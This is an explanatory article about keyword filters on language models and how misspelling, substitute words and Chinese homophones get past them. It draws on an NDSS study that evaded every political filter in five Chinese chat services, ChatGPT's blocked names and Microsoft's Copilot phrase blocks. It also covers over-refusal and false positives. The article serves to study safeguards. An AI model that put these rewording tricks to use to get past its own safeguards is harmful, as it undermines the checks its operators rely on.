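# Misspelling and word substitution as ways around keyword-based refusal in language models

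## What keyword rules are and how rewording gets around them

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will try to answer almost any text a user sends unless something stops it. The oldest and simplest way for companies to stop certain requests is a keyword rule, which blocks or refuses text that contains a listed word or combination of words. A program checks the text for matching strings of letters without interpreting its meaning. This makes keyword rules fast and predictable, but also easy to get around, because people can express the same meaning in many different strings. If a user misspells a listed word, or says that another word will stand for it, the program finds no match, while the model may still follow the request without difficulty.

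Models can also refuse requests when the system has no keyword list. Their refusals sometimes track particular words so closely that users suspect a hidden list.

### Where a refusal can arise

The simplest keyword rule is an exact-match word list. Amazon Web Services' *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes an optional word filter for Bedrock, its service for renting language models. Customers can enter up to 10,000 items of up to three words each, and the filter blocks exact matches in users' prompts, the model's responses, or both. Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* describes a similar tool that accepts both exact strings and regular expressions, which are patterns that can match many strings. Both tools use explicit keyword rules, written by people and readable by anyone with the right access.

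A guard model is a separate model that classifies requests or answers as allowed or not. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives the example of LlamaGuard, a version of Meta's Llama model with extra training for this job. A guard model learns from labelled examples instead of using a word list. If a word appears mostly in examples labelled harmful, the guard can end up treating the word itself as a warning sign, which from outside looks just like a keyword rule. AWS sells both kinds of safeguard, and its *Create your guardrail* lists the exact-match word filter separately from content filters, which detect categories such as hate or violence, and from "denied topics", which the customer defines.

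The model can also refuse without any separate software, through a trained refusal learned in safety training. Here too there is no list to inspect, only the model's numerical weights. But some words, called trigger words, make a refusal more likely whatever the user is asking, and researchers have measured how much a single one changes the likelihood of refusal.

The output filter comes last and checks the model's text before the user sees it. It can use a word list, as the AWS filter does when a customer applies it to responses, or a guard model. A guard model that passes a prompt as safe may flag it correctly once it also has the answer, according to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, distinguishes guards that wait for the whole response from those that classify it piece by piece as the model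 generates it.

Companies combine these layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes trained refusals, safety classifiers around the model and later detection of abuse. Anthropic's programming interface for Claude gives developers different signals when a classifier interrupts the answer, when the input fails validation, and when the model writes a refusal as ordinary text. Someone typing into a chat window often sees only a polite message, which is poor evidence that a word list exists.

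### A pizzeria bans pineapple

Suppose a pizzeria runs a cooking assistant and doesn't want it to give out recipes with pineapple. The owner installs an input filter with one keyword rule, which blocks any message containing the string "pineapple". Four customers then send messages to the assistant.

| What the message does | Contains "pineapple"? | Does the owner want to stop it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
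| Asks for a pineapple pizza recipe | Yes | Yes | Blocked, rightly |
| Asks for the same recipe but writes "pinaepple" | No | Yes | Passes, wrongly |
| States that "lantern" will mean a spiky tropical fruit with a leafy crown, then asks for a lantern pizza | No | Yes | Passes, wrongly |
| Asks whether a sauce contains pineapple, because of an allergy | Yes | No | Blocked, wrongly |

Misspellings and defined substitutes such as "lantern" both get past a keyword rule, but they pose different problems. A misspelling keeps most of the original letters in roughly the right order, so a program that measures similarity of spelling, or corrects the text first, may still catch it. A defined substitute is a word or symbol used in the conversation to stand for another word, and it need not share any letters with the word it replaces. "Lantern" is ordinarily harmless and takes on its meaning here only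 from the sentence that defines it. If that sentence came three messages earlier, a filter that checks one message at a time can't detect the substitution.

Applying the same rule to the model's output would help the owner somewhat. A model that recognizes a misspelling of "pineapple" will probably spell the word correctly in its recipe, and the output filter will then catch it. But if the user has defined "lantern" to mean pineapple, the model may keep writing "lantern", which the filter will miss. The output filter also makes things worse for the customer with the allergy, because even a question that avoids the word will fail if the answer contains it.

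### How a model reads a word it has never seen

The example in the second row of the table depends on the model interpreting "pinaepple" correctly. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, so the model does not process the text letter by letter.

Most current models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding. Training the tokenizer starts with single characters (strictly, bytes), finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. To split a new text, the tokenizer starts from single characters again and applies the merges in the order it learned them. Common words therefore end up whole and rare ones stay in pieces. *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023) illustrates this with GPT-2, an early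 OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Every word of "taking a ride on a boat" is a single token, but "vessel" is split into "ves" and "sel".

A tokenizer might split "pineapple" into "pine" and "apple", though the exact split varies between tokenizers. Swapping two letters gives "pinaepple", where neither token can form because the letters the tokenizer would merge are no longer adjacent. The result might be "pin", "ae" and "pple". Each token enters the model as an arbitrary number, so the numbers for "pple" and "apple" don't reflect their similar spelling.

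Capable models usually recover the misspelled word anyway, partly because their training text from the internet contains many misspellings where the intended word is obvious. In *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) cite estimates of misspelling rates from 1–2% for careful retyping of printed text to 10–15% for web queries.

The surrounding words resolve much of the remaining ambiguity. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of the typo "acress" in the phrase "versatile acress whose". A corrector that uses only the frequency of each candidate word and the likelihood of each typo ranks "across" slightly above "actress". When the corrector also uses the word on either side, context alone favors "actress" by 210 to 1. A language model can use the whole conversation, so a misspelled fruit name in a message about pizza, ham and tinned rings in syrup has few possible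 readings.

Some evidence also suggests that language models start reassembling scrambled words in the first layer of the network. *Word Form Matters* (2025) gave models words with scrambled letters and measured attention, the weight that a model gives to other tokens when it processes a given one. The last token of a scrambled word gave substantial weight to the word's own pieces from the first layer, and this weight rose with the degree of scrambling.

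*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models handle text that is split into tokens in unusual ways, using 20 standard benchmarks. The spelling of the questions stayed the same, but the text was split either by dividing the normal tokens further at random or by breaking it into single characters. The models had never trained on such sequences. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance with random splits and 90.8% with single characters. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%. The models that scored best under normal conditions also lost the least performance.

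These questions contained no spelling mistakes, so the figures are only indirect evidence about misspelling. A follow-up test in the same work is more direct. Zheng and colleagues asked two versions of Llama-3.1-8B to repeat an oddly cut word while correcting any typos, and both succeeded more than 90% of the time. They then showed each version a real misspelling beside a correctly spelled but oddly cut word and asked which was misspelled. The two versions answered correctly 48.2% and 55.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The models could therefore usually recover an oddly cut word even though they could barely tell it from a typo. A real typo is presumably somewhat harder, since it also removes or displaces letters.

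Tests in English alone, though, make the models look more robust than they are in many other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports similar tests in 27 languages. Under random cuts, the average relative loss was about 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. Losses were comparatively small in English and larger in languages such as Basque and Dutch. On a multilingual question-answering test, the loss fell from 14.6% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version. All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the leading commercial systems probably cope better.

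### The recognition gap

Evasion is possible only if the model can understand requests that the safeguard doesn't recognise. If the safeguard is meant to block requests for a pineapple recipe, it can be evaded with any text that the model would understand as such a request but the safeguard would not recognise as one.

If a user mangles a word so badly that the model can't interpret it, the message gets past the rule but achieves nothing. Replacing a weak model with a stronger one while keeping the old word list makes evasion easier, because the new model can interpret more rewordings while the list still matches only what it did before.

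A guard model can catch some rewordings that keyword rules miss, since it can often read "pinaepple" just as the main model can, but it won't necessarily catch them all. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the company's safety classifiers as smaller AI systems, and a smaller model may miss a rewording that a larger one understands.

Trained refusal can have gaps even though the network that understands a request is also the one that declines it. Ghosh and Jyothi cite work by Renato Geh and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that splitting a harmful English request into tokens in deliberately chosen ways can get it past a model's safety training without changing a letter. The model still understands the text well enough to comply, but it does not refuse. Models evidently learn understanding and refusing separately, and training on one set of forms does not guarantee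 that both carry over to another.

### Why a list cannot keep up

An obvious repair is to add the misspellings to the list. Suppose each misspelling is a single edit that deletes, replaces or inserts one letter, or swaps two neighbouring letters. A word of *n* letters then allows *n* deletions, *n* − 1 swaps, 25*n* replacements and 26(*n* + 1) insertions, for a total of 53*n* + 25. For nine letters that is 9 + 8 + 225 + 260 = 502. Peter Norvig's *How to Write a Spelling Corrector* (2007) gives 54*n* + 25 because it also counts replacing a letter with itself.

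The number of different misspellings is 491, not 502, because some edits coincide. Deleting either of the two adjacent p's in "pineapple" gives the same string, swapping them changes nothing, and doubling any letter gives the same result whether the new letter goes before or after the old one. The pizzeria's rule catches the 52 misspellings that add a letter at the very front or very end, because they still contain the whole word "pineapple". The other 439 get through.

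At a few hundred entries per word, the AWS limit of 10,000 entries covers only twenty nine-letter words and their single-edit misspellings. With two edits, even one word can far exceed the limit. Norvig's program produces 90,902 different strings from the nine-letter word "something". These counts include only the 26 lower-case letters, with no digits, spaces, punctuation or foreign alphabets.

Accidental typos vary much less than these totals suggest. Most involve a single letter, and in one of Norvig's test sets only 23 of 400 misspellings were more than two edits from the right word. A list with all the single-edit variants would catch most customers who type badly. It would do little against a customer who misspells a word on purpose, since that person needs only one string that the list lacks.

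A pattern, or a program that measures distance between spellings, can cover thousands of variants with one entry, but it can also match unrelated words. For example, a rule that bans every word within two edits of "something" would also ban "seething", "smoothing" and "soothing". "Pineapple" is long and unusual enough to have few such neighbours, but short words have many. Accidental typos also often produce real words. Jurafsky and Martin cite studies in which these make up between 25% and 40% of all spelling errors.

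Against a defined substitute none of this helps. Any word can serve as one, so the complete list of possible substitutes is the dictionary.

### Two kinds of error

The pizzeria's rule flags harmless messages and misses unwanted ones. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses, where "harmful" means whatever the operator wants to stop. In the table, the rule missed two of three unwanted requests, a false negative rate of 67%, and flagged the one harmless message, a false positive rate of 100%. These rates come from four invented messages, so they can't be used to estimate error rates in real traffic. Researchers call it over-refusal when a language model refuses a harmless request, such as the allergy question, because it resembles a forbidden one.

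The false negative rate is a share of harmful messages and the false positive rate is a share of harmless ones, so when harmful requests are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, a detector with a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 900 of them but also flags 9,990 harmless messages, about eleven for each harmful one it catches.

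Operators have to decide whether they would rather block harmless texts or miss harmful ones, and the choice presumably depends on how much damage misuse could do. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct triggers and counts sessions instead of harmless texts, so it is not a false positive rate. In biology, Anthropic blocked almost all queries at launch. It accepted the many false positives it expected because it believed misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

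Both errors are older than language models. In April 1996, the profanity filter at AOL, an internet provider, stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Engineers still call this the Scunthorpe problem. Some forum operators later wrote filters with exceptions, which block "butt" but allow "butter". Email filters had the opposite problem. Once they began to score messages by word statistics, spammers padded their advertisements with words rarely found in spam, hoping the filter would classify them as ordinary mail.

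## Political word filters in five Chinese chat services

Some widely used language models still run behind word filters of this older kind. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues examined five chat services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. They presented the study in February 2026 at NDSS, a computer security conference. All five used separate software to block some political questions, in addition to whatever the models had learned to refuse. The researchers eventually got past the input and output filters for every question those filters had blocked.

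### Why the providers add filters

Chinese rules require generative AI services to "uphold the core socialist values", and in July 2023 the authorities reportedly ordered two sites to stop offering such services because they had not met the legal requirements. Trained refusal gives companies subject to these rules little protection, because models choose their words partly at random and may refuse a question once and answer it the next time.

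*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260), requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of at least 300 questions that it should refuse. The model must also refuse no more than 5% of a set of at least 300 questions that it should answer, which include questions about China's political system and history.

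TC260 also tells providers to use keywords, classifiers and other means to check what users type, and to take measures such as suspending service when someone enters forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. For safety assessments, it recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly. This doesn't prove that any company runs the same list on live conversations, but a company that maintains one obviously could.

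A national standard replaced the legal basis for these targets in November 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, still requires keyword checks on input but moves the 10,000-word library to an appendix of reference methods. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

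### Telling a filter from a refusal

A DeepSeek input block looks the same on the screen as a trained refusal. Both appear as a polite sentence declining to discuss the subject, so Ablove and colleagues recorded the network traffic as well. Their program entered each question in a new chat and saved what appeared in the browser, while they decrypted the data passing between the browser and the company's server. The services send an answer in small pieces as the model generates it, with labels that mark web searches, errors and the end of the answer. By comparing the two records, the researchers could find text that had reached the computer but not stayed on the screen.

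Three services explicitly labelled blocked answers. DeepSeek ended normal answers with a code for a normal stop and blocked ones with a code for a content filter. Kimi used a similar code, and Qwen's error messages also indicated whether the input or the output was blocked. Doubao and Baidu-Chat sent no such errors, so the researchers inferred blocks from signs such as a missing answer together with a pop-up suggesting a change of subject. The classification is presumably a little less certain for those two.

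Trained refusals, by contrast, were short answers that arrived through the normal route and ended normally. The researchers counted 57 of them, 36 from DeepSeek. On average, a question that drew a trained refusal did so in only three of five runs, which helps explain why a provider with a 95% target would want a more dependable method.

Training also affected some answers that were not refusals. When asked in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang had lost his post as foreign minister, Qwen described the change as a normal rotation of officials in one of five runs. In the other four, it cited the official explanation and reports of an extramarital affair.

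### What the services blocked

Three experts on Chinese information controls helped the researchers write 80 questions likely to provoke censorship, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. The researchers sent all 240 versions to each service five times between 9 and 16 March 2025, for 1,200 tests per service. In the table, a question counts as blocked if it was stopped in at least one of the five runs.

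| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified (of 80) | Traditional (of 80) | Total (of 240) | Stage where most blocks occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | Output |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | Output |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | Output |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | Input |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | Input |

The experts chose the questions for their sensitivity, so these totals don't measure how often the services block ordinary conversation. Counting a question as blocked after a single block also makes inconsistent filters look stricter than they are. DeepSeek blocked 37% of the questions at least once, but only 230 of its 1,200 tests (19%).

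All five services can search the web before answering, which gives them another point at which to block. Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped before it sent any search results. Baidu-Chat, Kimi and DeepSeek sometimes stopped after the results had arrived but before the first word of an answer. Nearly a third of Kimi's blocks came after a search. Excluding questions blocked at input, DeepSeek answered 88% of the time when it skipped the search and only 22% when it completed one. Since DeepSeek itself selects when to search, part of that gap may come from differences between the questions it searched for and those it didn't.

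If the input filter of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question once, it blocked that question in all five runs. Qwen's filter, for example, blocked 33 questions, for a total of 165 blocks. Baidu-Chat was the exception, with only one input block in the whole study. Baidu-Chat did most of its early blocking at the start of the search.

Output blocking was much less regular. Only 29 of 349 output-blocked questions, about 8%, met a block in every run. (The 349 exceeds 240 because a question counts once for each service that blocked it.)

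An output filter that always blocks the same words could still produce this pattern, because it checks a different answer each time. Suppose half of a model's possible answers to a question contain a listed word. The chance that all five runs trigger the filter is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%, while the chance that at least one does is about 97%. DeepSeek and Baidu-Chat most reliably blocked questions whose answers can hardly avoid certain words. "Who is the leader of China?" calls for Xi Jinping's name, and DeepSeek's output filter stopped the answer in at least four of five runs in each language.

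### Evidence for a word list

Nobody outside the companies can read the filters' code, so the evidence for keyword matching comes from how the filters behave. Ablove and colleagues extracted names and other sensitive terms from each blocked question and submitted them on their own. Every question blocked at input, or by Baidu-Chat before its search, contained at least one term or combination of terms that triggered the filter by itself. A pair of names contains no request, so the filter must have reacted to the words themselves.

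Earlier research on the messaging service WeChat had also found rules triggered only when several words appeared together, which are more selective than single-word rules. If the pizzeria in the earlier example blocked only messages that contained both "pineapple" and "pizza", customers could ask about pineapple juice, but the customer with the allergy would still be blocked when asking whether a pizza contained pineapple.

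The differences between languages suggest that the filters use word lists. Their reaction to bare terms doesn't prove this, since a guard model can also learn to treat a name as a warning sign. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked exactly the same input questions in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Qwen's input filter stopped two of the three English questions about disputed sovereignty, but the service answered both in full more than half the time in either Chinese script. Software can convert one Chinese script into the other fairly easily, while English terms need a separate list. A classifier that judged meaning would probably have treated translations of the same question more alike.

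The filters' response to altered spelling also suggests that they match keywords rather than use a guard model. The researchers changed letters in the English terms and replaced Chinese characters with others that sound the same. With these changes, all 41 distinct questions that had been blocked at input got past the input filter. A decent guard model should have recognised at least some of the altered words, since language models can usually read them.

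Chinese homophones are harder for a filter to catch than English misspellings, which still resemble the original word. A homophone can be an entirely different character, so a program will find no resemblance unless it first converts the characters to sounds. A reader can recover the original by saying the phrase aloud. *The answers that disappear* (AIthropology Lab, 2026) reports that in January 2018 the social network Weibo temporarily blocked a Chinese #MeToo hashtag, and users replaced it with the characters for "rice bunny", which are pronounced "mi tu".

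A substitute that becomes popular can end up on the list too. Qwen, DeepSeek, Doubao and Kimi all blocked a question about the meaning of "May 35th", a well-known way to refer to 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek's input filter also reacted to "The Song of Grass Mud Horse", a satirical song named after an invented animal whose name sounds like an obscenity. Weekly updates can catch widely used expressions but can't anticipate one that a user invents for a single conversation.

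### Getting past the output filter

Disguising the question isn't enough to get past an output filter, because the model may spell the forbidden name correctly in its answer, as with "lantern" in the pizzeria example. The researchers asked the models to use other words or altered spellings for sensitive terms in their replies. They eventually obtained a relevant answer that passed every filter for all 197 different questions that had met an output block.

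More than a third of the final prompts included at least one term subject to input blocking, so the input and output filters probably share some blocked terms, which would make the output filter a less independent check than it might seem.

Experts helped choose the terms, and the researchers kept adjusting their wording until it worked. The perfect success rate therefore shows that some wording could get past the filters for each question, not that an ordinary user would find it on the first attempt. The result also applies only to the external filters. Disguising words would not necessarily have helped if the model itself had refused to discuss a subject.

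### Answers that arrive before the block

Chat services display text as the model generates it because users don't like to wait for a complete answer. An output filter may therefore find a listed word only after much of the answer has reached the user's computer. In one of the study's examples, Qwen sent a complete two-sentence answer naming Xi Jinping as China's leader, but the user was left with only a warning about inappropriate content.

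Ablove and colleagues found that interrupted answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as complete ones, while Kimi's were shorter. Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer but hid most of it in the browser, sometimes leaving only a word or two visible. In an example from the researchers' conference talk, the page showed one sentence about the Cultural Revolution while the network traffic contained several paragraphs.

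The services also leaked search results. When a service blocked a question after searching, it had already sent links to much of the information it was withholding, an average of 27 links per question in Kimi's case. Seven of the 33 web domains that appeared most often across the five services were inaccessible from mainland China, including those of Wikipedia and *The New York Times*.

A provider can prevent these leaks by holding text back until the filter has checked it, though this slows the reply. The researchers warned in their talk that the leaks might not last. Twenty months after the March 2025 tests, DeepSeek, at least, was still showing text before blocking it. On 17 November 2026, AIthropology Lab asked DeepSeek in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. The service found 29 search results, opened five pages and began to summarise them on the screen, then replaced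 everything with a one-line refusal. The test covered six questions and nine models on a single night, so it shows that the behaviour persists but not how common it is.

### Harmless questions that met a block

Kimi's input filter blocked a question asking who leads China when it was written in Simplified Chinese but not in Traditional Chinese, and DeepSeek's output filter usually stopped the answer. Chinese state media print this fact every day. TC260 lists China's political system among the subjects models should answer questions about, so these blocks look like false positives even by the regulator's own standard.

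Some later models also refused questions that had nothing to do with politics. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) gave twenty models excerpts from companies' annual reports and asked about matters such as revenue and business segments. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company whose report quotes a speech by Xi. Zhipu's GLM 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused questions about the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions business disruption from protests in Hong Kong. Kimi also refused six questions about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive.

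Spörer then found good evidence that Kimi's refusals came from outside the model. Moonshot's programming interface rejected 20 questions as "high risk", but Kimi answered all 20 when identical requests reached the same Moonshot system through another company's service. Testing only through that service would have missed the filter.

These errors were rare. In the benchmark's final data, the eight models from Chinese companies refused 18 of 23,736 attempts, or 0.08%, not counting Kimi's 20 refusals on its own interface. But the errors cluster in documents that happen to mention a listed subject, as the old profanity filters' errors clustered in Scunthorpe, so the average understates the risk for someone analysing Kweichow Moutai.

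### How far the findings carry

The NDSS study describes software from March 2025, and the services were already changing during the research. The researchers ran the main tests from the United States. Input blocking was similarly consistent in shorter tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, but users in mainland China may encounter different filters.

Newer models may also need fewer visible blocks because their answers already follow the official line, a form of control that a count of blocked questions misses. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) calls this steering and reports that Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-4B refused none of 16 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, yet received the maximum score for steered answers. In a larger benchmark by the German company Aleph Alpha, summarised in Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději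 odmítne* (2026), models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what makes political requests sensitive by changing one feature at a time. Chinese models refused more often when an otherwise identical request concerned China instead of a foreign or fictional place. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. A word list can easily detect a country's name but is much less able to distinguish criticising from organising.

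The experiments by Liu and colleagues can't separate external filters from restrictions in the models' weights, though the gap between China and other places also appeared in models whose weights anyone can download. The distinction matters to people who run their own copies, because a filter on Alibaba's servers affects only users of Alibaba's service, while a trained refusal is in every copy of the model.

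Political censorship also differs from preventing dangerous uses. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) treats censorship as the subset of refusals that result from a subject's political sensitivity. *R1dacted* (2025) distinguishes restrictions specific to one model, such as DeepSeek's R1, from safety norms that most developers share. Political subjects often involve distinctive names and dates, which a word list can catch more easily than a request for dangerous technical help phrased in ordinary words.

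Evasion also matters less for political censorship than for blocking weapon instructions. Liu and colleagues cite the political scientist Margaret Roberts, who argued in 2018 that censorship can work through friction, because many people give up when information becomes inconvenient to find, even if a determined person can still get it. By that measure, the five services' filters may still stop many people despite being easy to evade. Friction is less useful for blocking weapon instructions, because one determined person may be enough to cause the harm.

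## Blocked names in ChatGPT and blocked phrases in Microsoft's image generator

The Chinese services filter whole subjects because regulators require it. American companies have also used word lists, sometimes to fix a single embarrassing fault quickly. OpenAI blocked certain people's names in ChatGPT, and Microsoft blocked phrases in its image generator after an employee complained to a regulator. The evidence for these blocks is more limited than for the Chinese filters, and comes from tests by journalists and users and a few company statements.

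### The names

In late November 2024, Reddit users began asking why ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". It would start an answer, then stop and report that it could not produce a response. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes the answer vanishing partway through, much as answers did in the Chinese services. Users soon found five more names with the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists them as Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

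ChatGPT had made false statements about at least two of these men. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 because the chatbot had said he was found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers, cited by Fortune (2023), said he had reported the bribes. Turley, an American law professor, found that ChatGPT had accused him of sexual harassment and cited a nonexistent *Washington Post* article as evidence. Scorza, an Italian data protection regulator, had publicised his requests that OpenAI stop using his personal data. Nobody outside the company seems to know why it blocked Faber, a television news anchor.

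ChatGPT wrote the name of Mark Walters normally when Ars Technica tried it, even though Walters, a radio host, had sued OpenAI for defamation. It blocked the name of Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, even though he had never objected to anything ChatGPT wrote about him.

Ars Technica traced the filter to Hood's case and suggested that it began in April 2023. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objected that this was still speculation. Zittrain then asked OpenAI and published its reply in *The Atlantic* on 17 December 2024 (reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space*, 2025). The company said that it blocked a tiny number of names, either after privacy requests or because the model kept inventing things about the person. It said it had added the patch in early 2023 and intended to build something more refined. OpenAI apparently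 blocked Zittrain's own name after someone there spot-checked a few professors and saw fabrications. The reply broadly supports Ars Technica's account of the filter's origin, though OpenAI would not discuss anyone else's case.

The block on "David Mayer" was a mistake. OpenAI first said only that ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy, then that one of its tools had wrongly flagged the name. *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that the company had lifted that block by 3 December, but the other five names still produced errors. If a tool can flag a name by mistake, software presumably added at least some entries without anyone checking them.

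### A check on the answer

Felton (2024), in *ChatGPT Won't Say The Name "David Mayer"*, found that ChatGPT would repeat "David Meyer" and other near-spellings. It would also discuss "David de Rothschild", although many users believed the block protected the banking heir David Mayer de Rothschild. The rule evidently matched a string of letters and could not identify a person.

404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that ChatGPT still failed when a user typed the name backwards and asked it to read from right to left. An input filter for "David Mayer" would not have matched that message, but the model followed the request and wrote the name forwards, which an output filter could match.

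Zittrain's experience also supports this. He asked ChatGPT who had founded the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre he co-founded. His question contained no blocked name. ChatGPT named two of his colleagues, and when he pressed it for more, it started again and broke off. Yet it could write his name with a middle initial, or replace the name with an unrelated word if the user asked it to, like "lantern" in the pizzeria example.

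404 Media also found that typing a blocked name anywhere in a message ended the chat. An output filter could explain this too, because a reply often repeats a name from the question, but the tests don't rule out a second check on the input.

The filter was separate from the model, whatever its exact position. Ars Technica reported that the same names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, so the block was part of the ChatGPT product. Zittrain also saw one answer stop before his name and another stop a couple of syllables into it, whereas a trained refusal would normally be a complete sentence.

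Some users suspected a glitch token, a token so rare in training that it makes a model behave strangely. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* points out that glitch tokens had not caused this error message before. Most tokenizers would also split the first name from the surname, so there would be no single rare token to cause the error.

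ChatGPT could only guess why its answers were being cut off, because the model had no information about the software responsible. It told one newspaper that it wasn't sure what had happened and gave another a list of possible causes, including privacy and incomplete data.

### Namesakes and planted names

Blocking a name affects everyone who has that name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* mentions a user who entered "David Mayer" as their own name in ChatGPT's settings and found that the chatbot would not acknowledge it. The rule was meant to stop false or private statements about a few people, but it also stopped every true and harmless sentence containing their names, which was the same fault as the Scunthorpe filter's.

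One David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester, had already suffered from a cruder kind of name matching. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) reports that the coincidence disrupted his travel, froze his financial transactions and blocked his correspondence until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI would not say whether his case was connected to the ChatGPT block.

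Blocking names also harmed the people OpenAI meant to protect. Turley told the newspaper that it was chilling for a chatbot to name academics falsely and for its maker then to have them "effectively erased". When asked who founded Zittrain's research centre, ChatGPT gave an incomplete answer, which arguably replaced the old inaccuracies about him with a new one.

People can also trigger a predictable block on purpose. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type inside a picture of an equation. When a user gave ChatGPT the picture, the chat stopped, and the user might have had no idea why. Ars Technica predicted that a website owner could similarly hide a blocked name in a page to stop ChatGPT from processing it. If the filter checked only output, a planted name would work only when the answer repeated it. Even without an attacker, someone who asked for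 a summary of a page about Brian Hood could easily have triggered the block.

### Phrases blocked in Copilot Designer

Microsoft's word list was a response to a public complaint by Shane Jones, one of its software engineers. He had tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time and reported violent and sexual pictures to Microsoft in December 2023. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. Two days later, the television network CNBC reported that Copilot was blocking "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang reference to cannabis, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). CNBC had earlier found that prompts about abortion rights could produce pictures of demons and monsters. Stuff's *Microsoft censors Copilot AI prompts* (2024) independently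 confirmed the three blocks.

The on-screen message left little doubt that Microsoft was matching words. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing*, it warned that "some words" might be "automatically blocked" and that this sometimes happened to safe content by mistake. A request for an image of children playing assassins with assault rifles drew a different reply citing ethical principles and Microsoft's policies. That looks more like a trained refusal, though the wording alone doesn't prove it.

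Blocking these phrases made false positives almost inevitable. "Pro choice" and "pro life" are the ordinary names of the two sides in the American abortion debate, and a block on "four twenty" would presumably stop someone asking for a picture of a station clock showing that time. Repeated mistaken blocks could also lock users out, because Microsoft warned that repeated violations might lead to automatic suspension.

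IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reports that the blocked terms also included the misspelling "pro choce". Counted in the same way as for "pineapple", the word "choice" alone has 337 different single-edit misspellings. If a Microsoft employee entered "pro choce" by hand, that entry covered only one of them. Microsoft may instead have used a program that blocks anything spelled similarly to a listed phrase. That would cover the other 336 too, but "pro life" is only one letter away from "pro line", so a shop advertising a professional line of tools might find its request blocked. One blocked misspelling isn't enough to tell which method Microsoft used.

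Spelling was a minor part of the problem. CNBC could still get bloody scenes with disfigured faces by asking for a car accident, and "automobile accident" produced images of women in lacy clothing sitting on wrecked cars. Copilot refused when Windows Central's reporter typed only "automobile accident", but it made the picture when the reporter put the same two words in a polite question. A rule that blocks a phrase wherever it occurs would have stopped both requests. The rule may have compared only whole prompts, or another safeguard or chance may have decided the result.

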